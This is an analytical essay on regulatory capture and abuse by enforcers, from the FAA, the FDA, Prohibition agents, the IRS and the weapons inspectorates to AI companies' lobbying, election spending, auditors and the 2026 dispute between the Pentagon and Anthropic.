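In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service, which was responsible for offshore safety, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. Investigators had already documented bribery, lavish gifts and improper relationships between its staff and the industry. The columnist Gerald O'Driscoll called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP". *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, by the legal scholar Shapiro, cites the spill as an abject failure to protect the public where companies had considerable influence.

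The political scientist Christopher Carrigan disagrees. He accepts that the misconduct happened, but argues that it does not explain why the agency put production ahead of safety. Elected politicians had made it responsible for both, and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. When the agency hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to drilling, it was doing what it had been told. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer make a similar argument about coal mines. They found that changes of political leadership and public attention after accidents affected how strictly the US mine safety agency enforced its rules, apart from the industry's influence. In their view, some apparent capture is the policy of a pro-business government that voters chose.

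Carrigan is right that the scandals are weaker evidence of capture than they seem. The most notorious one, in 2008, involved staff in Colorado who sold the government's share of oil and gas and did not inspect rigs, although inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts from companies. But oil companies had resisted a compulsory system for managing safety risks since the early 1990s, and the government imposed one only after the spill. That looks like corrosive capture, the kind that weakens regulation. However, a mandate from Congress worked in the same direction, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects. The Interior Department split the agency into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue, which was sensible whether the problem was capture or the mandate.

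### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf. US law allows such delegation, and Boeing had selected and managed these employees itself since 2009.

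The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published the harshest account in September 2020. Its investigators described FAA managers who overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. They also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound.

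The failure was partly due to deception. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. A regulator who approves something because a company lied has failed, but has not necessarily been captured. The rules on delegation are stronger evidence of capture. Manufacturers had lobbied for years to do more of their own certification, and Congress expanded the practice about three weeks before the first crash.

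The FAA also had a good reason to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency needed Boeing's engineers because it had fewer of its own and they knew less about the plane. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that when a subject is this complex, relying on the industry can be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. In that case the industry often gets its way, and an outsider cannot infer capture from that alone.

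The House findings suggest that industry repeatedly influenced the FAA, but not that passengers would have been safer without the agency, since the preceding decade was one of the safest in US airline history.

### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines. Critics say this makes the FDA depend on the industry it regulates for money.

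Carpenter, who has studied the FDA for much of his career, rejects the older theory that it protects established drug companies from competition. According to Wallach, Carpenter is more sympathetic to the idea that the FDA's reliance on fees let the industry's political organisations shape the debate about regulation, and that this led to hurried reviews. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though FDA staff disputed the data.

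Faster approval also helps patients, so it is hard to say whether speed or caution better serves the public. AIDS activists had demanded faster approval in the late 1980s, before the fees existed. In another study from 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew. If those figures are even roughly right, the policy that the industry wanted also benefited the public, even though it led to some lax reviews.

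Individual approvals can look much worse. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted that the evidence was inadequate and the other was undecided. FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had even prepared a joint briefing document with the company for those advisers. Patient groups, in the role of the Baptists, had also campaigned for approval. Aduhelm is a plausible case of capture in a single decision, but Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a consistent pattern. Carpenter points to such a pattern in the FDA's regulation of medical devices, which he describes in ProMarket as weakly captured.

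### Partial influence and regulation worse than none

Moss and Carpenter conclude that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, suffer some undue influence, but they suspect that strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, is quite rare. Their caution is warranted because their evidence comes largely from case studies, which miss the best-hidden influence. Wallach thinks their book also has a political purpose, to make the idea of capture useful to people who want more regulation.

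Strong capture is also harder to prove, because investigators have to estimate what would have happened without the regulator. Airline regulation was an exception because they could use California as a comparison. But they can't observe what would happen in the United States if companies could sell airliners and medicines without approval.

By Moss and Carpenter's formula, though, capture becomes strong with less favouritism when a regulation prevents little harm. Strong capture is therefore more likely in controls on airline fares and routes than in aircraft safety or drug approval.

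## When have enforcers broken or misused the rules they enforced?

Enforcers can break or misuse rules even if no industry has captured them. Some have sold their decisions to criminals, and others have used their powers against a ruler's opponents or secretly broken the rule they were supposed to uphold.

### Prohibition agents

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink. Federal prohibition agents could raid premises, seize liquor and arrest sellers. Their superiors issued permits for industrial alcohol, which factories needed and bootleggers could turn into drink. A bootlegger could make a fortune if an agent ignored the crime or an official gave him a permit.

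Prohibition agents earned little. According to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), 839 of the 943 agents in service in July 1920 earned $1,200 to $2,000 a year. Congress had let the government hire them outside the civil service rules, and politicians influenced who got the jobs. Few people stayed long. Between 1921 and 1925, 184 men held the 48 state director posts.

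By June 1930 the federal Prohibition service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, or about one for every eleven appointments. The grounds included bribery, extortion, theft and perjury. By early 1926 courts had convicted 148 officers and employees, some of them for drunkenness or disorderly conduct. The Wickersham Commission, the national commission that reviewed Prohibition enforcement, warned that the dismissals covered only misconduct that somebody had discovered and proved. Bribery is hard to discover because both sides want to hide it.

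Local politicians also protected the trade. When officials investigated large violations or tried to revoke an abused permit, the people under threat often turned to these politicians, who could get enforcement suspended. Some of the law's supporters also harmed enforcement, because they thought prohibition mattered more than constitutional limits on searches. Agents carried out many unlawful searches, courts threw out the resulting cases, and prosecutors and judges came to distrust the whole force.

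Congress brought Prohibition agents under civil service rules in 1927, and 59% of the existing staff who took the qualifying exam failed it. The bureau also began to train its agents, and starting pay rose to $2,300 by 1930. Dismissals for cause fell from 5.1% of staff in 1928 to 1.9% in 1930, either because the new agents were more honest or because their managers caught less misconduct. Repeal ended the ban in 1933, which left little time to see whether the reforms worked.

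### Tax and intelligence agencies

In the 1970s, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, had 2,800 special agents who could demand financial records without grounds to suspect a crime. After a scandal over political influence, a reorganisation in 1952 had moved most decisions about investigations to local offices. The Senate Church Committee's report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), describes how IRS headquarters got around that safeguard.

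In 1969 members of Congress and the White House complained that the IRS was neglecting activist groups. The IRS responded by creating a secret unit at headquarters, the Special Service Staff, partly because local offices would probably have resisted choosing targets by their politics. The unit worked from lists of activists, some from the FBI. It covered about 8,000 people and 3,000 groups, including the Ford Foundation and fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, without specific evidence that they had broken tax law. White House aide Tom Huston explained the purpose in a 1970 memo quoted in TIME's *More Evidence*, writing that the IRS could do by administrative action "what we cannot do in a courtroom".

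On a September 1971 tape quoted by the Christian Science Monitor, President Richard Nixon asked an aide whether they were going after the tax returns of likely Democratic rivals. The House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974) documents that in 1970 his staff obtained an IRS report on George Wallace, a potential opponent in the next presidential election. Damaging parts of the IRS report reached a newspaper columnist weeks before Wallace faced a primary in Alabama. Nixon also had the FBI tap the telephones of at least 17 people, supposedly to find out who was leaking secrets. The taps identified no leakers, but two of them supplied political news about Senator Edmund Muskie, another possible opponent.

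Sometimes officials refused to misuse their powers. In September 1972 Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave IRS head Johnnie Walters a list of 575 staff and donors of George McGovern, the Democratic presidential candidate, and asked him to investigate them. Walters and his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, agreed to do nothing. Dean tried again two weeks later and got the same answer. But the following March he told Nixon that he had other sources inside the IRS and no longer needed to go through Walters.

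These practices predate Nixon. The IRS began auditing right-wing groups in 1961 after President Kennedy criticised them. The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had allowed agencies to gather political intelligence, and some had encouraged it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI ran a programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt groups it considered dangerous, and once tried to provoke a tax investigation to keep a protest leader away from the Democratic convention. It also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers read as a demand that he kill himself. A former head of FBI intelligence testified that he had never heard anyone there ask whether such actions were legal.

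Most targets did not know about any of this, so they could not sue. Congress rarely asked how the agencies spent their money. The most effective resistance inside the government came from people with power of their own. In July 1970 Nixon approved Huston's plan for burglaries and mail opening. He withdrew it within weeks, after FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and the attorney general objected, but the CIA went on opening mail. Hoover was running COINTELPRO at the time, so he probably did not object mainly out of respect for the law.

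A new IRS commissioner learned of the Special Service Staff in 1973 and abolished it. In July 1974 the House committee voted 28 to 10 to charge Nixon with abusing his powers. Seven Republicans voted with the majority, and Nixon resigned the next month. In 1976 Congress restricted access to tax returns, and in 1978 it required court orders for most national-security wiretaps inside the country.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

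The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. A depositary keeps the official text and records which states have joined. This mostly clerical role gave the Soviet Union no power to inspect anyone. Its power to veto any action by the United Nations Security Council, which receives complaints about breaches of the treaty, gave it far more influence over enforcement.

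The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Britain's original draft provided for on-site verification and banned research, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions, according to the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, writing for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. That programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March 1975.

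Much of the Soviet work on biological weapons took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet government had also spent decades falsely accusing the United States of biological warfare, as Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

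The deception began to fail in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990. The Soviet foreign ministry, which answered for the treaty abroad, let Biopreparat, the offender, help write the reply. Biopreparat's deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov, took the text to the ministry, where a deputy minister told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation at the University of Maryland (2013).

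In April 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme. The article *Soviet biological weapons program* reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas conclude that officials did not obey him. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the two historians also think Russia may have kept parts of the programme. The defector and the Soviet collapse exposed the violation, but nobody has shown that it fully ended.

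Leitenberg and Zilinskas assign some blame to the United States. In the late 1960s it ran a disinformation campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. It publicly gave up its real programme in 1969, but the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to prove that they had stopped. States that obeyed an unverified limit on AI training would have the same difficulty.

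### Spies among the weapons inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Its inspectors had the right to enter any site in the country without warning. UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence.

Iraq hid weapons material from UNSCOM's inspectors, so they began listening to the radio traffic of the security units that were moving it. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks, and that the British deciphered the recordings. The eavesdropping served UNSCOM's mandate, but it was also useful to governments that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, because some of the same units protected him.

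A second operation had no such justification, because it intercepted messages that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that American intelligence services had hidden agents and equipment in UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, US technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and operated, and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders.

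The evidence for the first operation is stronger than for the second. The US government confirmed that it had listened to Iraqi security forces with UNSCOM's help. Gellman's account of the second operation relied on documents and unnamed officials. A White House spokesman told CBS News in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. Other countries may also have used inspectors as spies. Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that states with business interests in Iraq, notably France and Russia, had done so.

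The timing suggests that the revelations about American spying played a smaller role in UNSCOM's end than Vest and Madsen argued. Iraq had stopped cooperating during 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British bombing began. The main press reports appeared in the following months and made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, since Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying and now had evidence. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, which employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Its inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

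### What the cases have in common

The stakes were high in all four cases. A decision could be worth a fortune to a bootlegger or help win an election, and the Soviet and Iraqi cases involved military advantage. The other conditions that people often blame for abuse apply less consistently.

Secrecy mattered in three of the cases, but the public knew that prohibition agents took bribes. Publicity did not stop the bribery, probably because thousands of agents worked across the country and each new one faced the same temptation. Low pay and careless hiring explain the agents' corruption better than secrecy does.

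Outside checks were weak for different reasons. Prohibition agents faced prosecutors and courts, but corruption had also spread to local police and prosecutors. The tax service's targets could not challenge files they did not know existed. No inspector could visit the Soviet laboratories, and UNSCOM could not readily investigate the governments it depended on.

Many of those responsible also thought their purpose excused them from the rules, though an agent could take a bootlegger's money without thinking so. Some supporters of prohibition thought their cause excused them from following the Constitution, and an FBI witness justified opening mail by "the greater good, the national security".

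### The chemical weapons inspectorate

Many enforcers do high-stakes work and handle secrets, and most never produce a scandal on this scale. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the ban on chemical weapons since 1997. Its inspectors enter military sites and private chemical plants, and they must keep much of what they learn confidential. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Nothing in the OPCW's known record resembles the spying through UNSCOM.

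In 2019 leaked documents showed that some OPCW staff disputed the organisation's finding that someone had probably used chlorine as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. Critics accused the OPCW of giving in to pressure from Western governments. It rejected the dissenters' case, and its later investigation blamed the Syrian air force.

The OPCW also works with high stakes and a good deal of secrecy, so those two conditions alone are not enough to produce serious abuse. It differs from the other enforcers in who watches it and who has to obey its rules. Its members include the United States, Russia, China and Iran, and each has a reason to expose any favour the OPCW shows the others. The United States and Russia also had to open their own arsenals to inspectors and destroy the weapons. The United States is still partly exempt, though, because a 1998 US law lets the president refuse a surprise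 inspection.

The OPCW may also have behaved well because it had less power to misuse. It mostly visits sites that governments have declared, and it cannot fine or arrest anyone. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any suspicious site in another member's territory. This is the OPCW power most like UNSCOM's, but it has never been tested in practice because no member has demanded such an inspection.

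The clearest abuse in the OPCW's history came from its own members, who voted in 2002 to remove its first director-general, José Bustani, partway through his term. The United States had asked for his removal, as the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas notes, and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said that the members had given in to political pressure. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set the decision aside in 2003, on the ground that officials whom governments can dismiss at will are open to pressure. Bustani received compensation but never got the job back.

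### How far the cases can guide us

These four failures are well known because they were so bad, so we can't use them to estimate how often enforcers misuse their powers. An estimate would also need to include agencies with similar powers and secrets that behaved well, and few people write long inquiries into those. The OPCW is the only successful comparison here, and it was chosen because it went well, so we can't say which of its features mattered most.

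Comparisons within a single case are more useful because more of the circumstances stay the same. The IRS gave in to political pressure in 1969 but refused to investigate McGovern's supporters in 1972, under the same president. The agency had a different head by then, which may explain part of the change. The requests also differed. In 1969, Congress and the White House made a general complaint about activists. The 1972 request was a list of the president's opponents, and it came during an election campaign, three months after burglars working for Nixon's campaign were arrested in the Democratic Party's offices at Watergate. Walters warned Dean that complying would make Watergate look like a "Sunday School picnic". He seems to have refused at least partly because he expected the public to find out.

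## Are AI companies capturing the bodies that oversee them?

No government agency has supervised frontier AI developers long enough to leave thousands of decisions for researchers to compare, as the patent examiners did. Most studies of capture in AI have therefore looked at how companies try to influence the rules, which is easier to observe than whether they succeed.

### Interviews, news reports and public comments

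For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They asked what captured AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about. In 15 interviews, experts raised agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal. Experts also raised lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13 interviews, industry influence on academics in 10, and companies' control over what officials learn in 9.

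Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed rules being used against competitors, though Stigler's theory might lead one to expect complaints about licences that keep out small rivals. Most did not think US policy was captured yet. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on which goals a captured policy was failing to serve.

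The interviews took place in early 2024, before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose models. They show which channels experts thought important, but not how much each one changed policy. Wei and colleagues also didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of such models, who might have described the same meetings differently.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They listed 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

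The total of 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is. A quarter of the articles came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture. The rest were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Some of the patterns, such as hyping a product, complaining about unfair rules and disregarding existing laws, are also far from capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that breaks a privacy law may or may not have weakened the enforcers first.

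News reports can establish that a particular meeting, donation or job move took place, but they are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because journalists miss quiet contacts and seldom write about routine decisions that nobody tried to influence. Birhane and colleagues accept that they can't link the patterns in their results to regulatory outcomes, but still urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

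Wagner's information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with material, is easier to check because US agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

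Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, but this is only mildly reassuring. They compared comments of equal length, so their results can't show whether companies send more pages. They also left out the reports that people attached to their comments, which is the kind of material that worried Wagner. A company's most persuasive information may be unpublished test results, for which there is nothing to cite. Many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule, so the researchers could not measure what regulators did with the evidence.

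### Lobbying, elections and jobs

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of the filings by the watchdog group POGO. That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's lobbyists work on many subjects besides AI.

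The filings also give some idea of whom the lobbyists meet. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). They discussed export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects.

Companies in the EU declare their lobbying budgets in a transparency register. In October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries and put the digital industry's spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. These totals cover all digital policy. On AI specifically, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with the industry, according to a figure cited by Wei and colleagues.

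AI companies and their backers have put far more into US elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, reports in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

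Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

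Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. The candidate, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", lost in November.

Campaign money can buy influence even when it fails to win elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish candidates who favoured unwelcome rules. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might drop an AI bill before anyone spends money against her. Leading the Future also put most of its autumn money into safe seats, where it was unlikely to change the result but might earn the winner's gratitude. However, there is no good evidence so far that the spending changed how anyone votes in Congress, and candidates may have learned from South Carolina that the industry's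 support is a liability.

The evidence on hiring is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases. In the articles they studied, Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent moves between government and industry, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the French AI developer Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that large developers have hired former congressional staff who helped write important AI policies. As the research on SEC lawyers showed, we can't tell from such moves alone whether the officials had been lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched patent examiners' decisions to their later employers, but nobody has yet done this for AI officials.

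### OpenAI and the drafts of the AI Act

The drafting of the EU's AI Act is a rare case where what a company asked for can be compared with what lawmakers wrote. The Commission's original 2021 proposal put the heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI. In 2022, lawmakers considered treating general-purpose models as high-risk too. That September, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system in itself. The paper also objected to an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for human work. TIME later obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request.

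The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the suggestion that general-purpose models were inherently high-risk and gave them a separate, shorter list of duties. OpenAI had asked for something close to this, but so had other companies, and a lawmaker could reasonably think that a model with thousands of uses does not belong in a category meant for specific uses.

An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry also tried to widen an exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download, and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The companies escaped the heaviest category of regulation, but the final Act kept binding duties, with lighter ones for many open-source models.

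The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the industry's participation. According to Birhane and colleagues, each stage of drafting weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. For example, the second draft would have required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved this to a list of risks they could choose to consider. The drafts don't show who caused the change.

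### Auditors whom the companies choose

In the United States, much of the oversight is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a safety accord with the White House. President Trump called it "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on some. Each must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

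Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends on the company it is supposed to judge. Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and finds that the safety controls on a new model are doubtful. A critical report that lost it the client would cost the firm $15 million in fees. A favourable report might carry a 5% chance of a later scandal that costs the firm $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million. The firm would therefore do better financially by approving the controls. It could do so without lying, by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt or agreeing to a narrower set of tests.

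Letting developers choose their auditors is a problem even if every auditor is honest, because some will be stricter than others and a developer can hire the one it expects to be easiest. Assigning auditors at random would remove that choice. Government testers could also check the auditors' work, if the testers were independent themselves.

A company might still choose a strict auditor if its customers or insurers would trust a lenient one less. But customers and insurers can't easily tell the two apart if they see only that an audit took place.

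### The dispute over evaluators

It is also unclear who is independent enough to do the auditing. Several groups already test frontier models, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think these groups are too close to the leading companies. Much of the criticism concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

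METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The first point removes the concern about a paying client. The second only partly answers the concern about his appointment, because people can know about an appointment, or hope for one, before it happens. There is no public evidence that the prospect of an appointment affected the investigation. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing models.

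Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Unlike ties to a company, which might make an evaluator too lenient, a belief that AI is extremely dangerous would more likely make her too strict. An evaluator with both could be lenient toward the companies her friends work for and harsh toward the rest. Kwak's work on cultural capture gives reason to take that possibility seriously.

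Alternative evaluators also have conflicts of interest. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations look too narrowly at performance. He may well be right, but his company could gain business if others agree. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would have good reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

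### What counts against capture

AI regulators need the developers' knowledge, much as the FAA needed Boeing's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant companies, which have their own interests to protect. Consultation is weak evidence of capture, because regulators need the companies' knowledge anyway. Stronger evidence would be officials repeatedly accepting company claims that they could have checked but didn't.

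The companies also disagree with one another, as the fight over Bores showed. A White House official complained to Curi that the leading developers "haven't agreed on anything". This helps a regulator, because companies that disagree have a reason to point out flaws in each other's proposals. It helps less where their interests coincide. For example, all six companies in the accord might prefer to pick their own auditors.

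*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. The greater concern, it argues, is that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves. A regulator could therefore serve private interests even if AI companies had no influence over it.

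The industry has also lost some fights. Stan notes that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the midterms. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The ballot measures concerned local building projects, so they are weak evidence of who controls safety rules. And in Peltzman's model, even a regulator who strongly favours an industry will sometimes disappoint it.

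### Does any case meet the standard of proof?

The strongest American case of capture may be the campaign against state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, despite some companies' support for the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order that curbs states' ability to regulate AI. Parts of the industry wanted these limits and had the means to press for them, and the president granted some of what Congress had refused.

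That does not yet prove capture by Carpenter's standard. The order fits Trump's general dislike of regulation, and he might have signed it anyway. Whether it harmed the public depends on what the state laws would have achieved. They might have prevented serious accidents, or they might mainly have made companies comply with fifty sets of rules. The argument over bank fees in Barbara Smiley's case was similar. The same doubts apply to the accord, since the White House already favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

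The evidence from the AI Act is better in one respect, because we have both OpenAI's request and the later text, but it doesn't show that the request determined the outcome. It is similarly unclear whether industry pressure caused the EU's recent decision to postpone the duties for high-risk uses. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

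These cases make it likely that companies have weakened some AI rules, or helped to keep them weak, but none of them proves capture. Weakening rules is closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against competitors that Stigler described. Audits under the accord could provide better evidence if the companies publish the results. Researchers could then check whether auditors who criticise a developer lose its business, and whether developers that change auditors get more favourable reports from the new auditors.

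## Are governments using AI oversight for other ends?

Officials can pressure companies as well as give in to pressure from them. A government with power over AI might use that power to punish a company, reward an ally or win an unrelated argument. The United States had several disputed cases in 2026, most of them involving Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Each time, the government said it was protecting national security, and it may have been. In judging each case, it helps to know whether officials treated similar companies alike, and whether they had their stated reasons before they acted or found them afterwards.

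### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have removed both bans.

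The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, most of which neither side disputes. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

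Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

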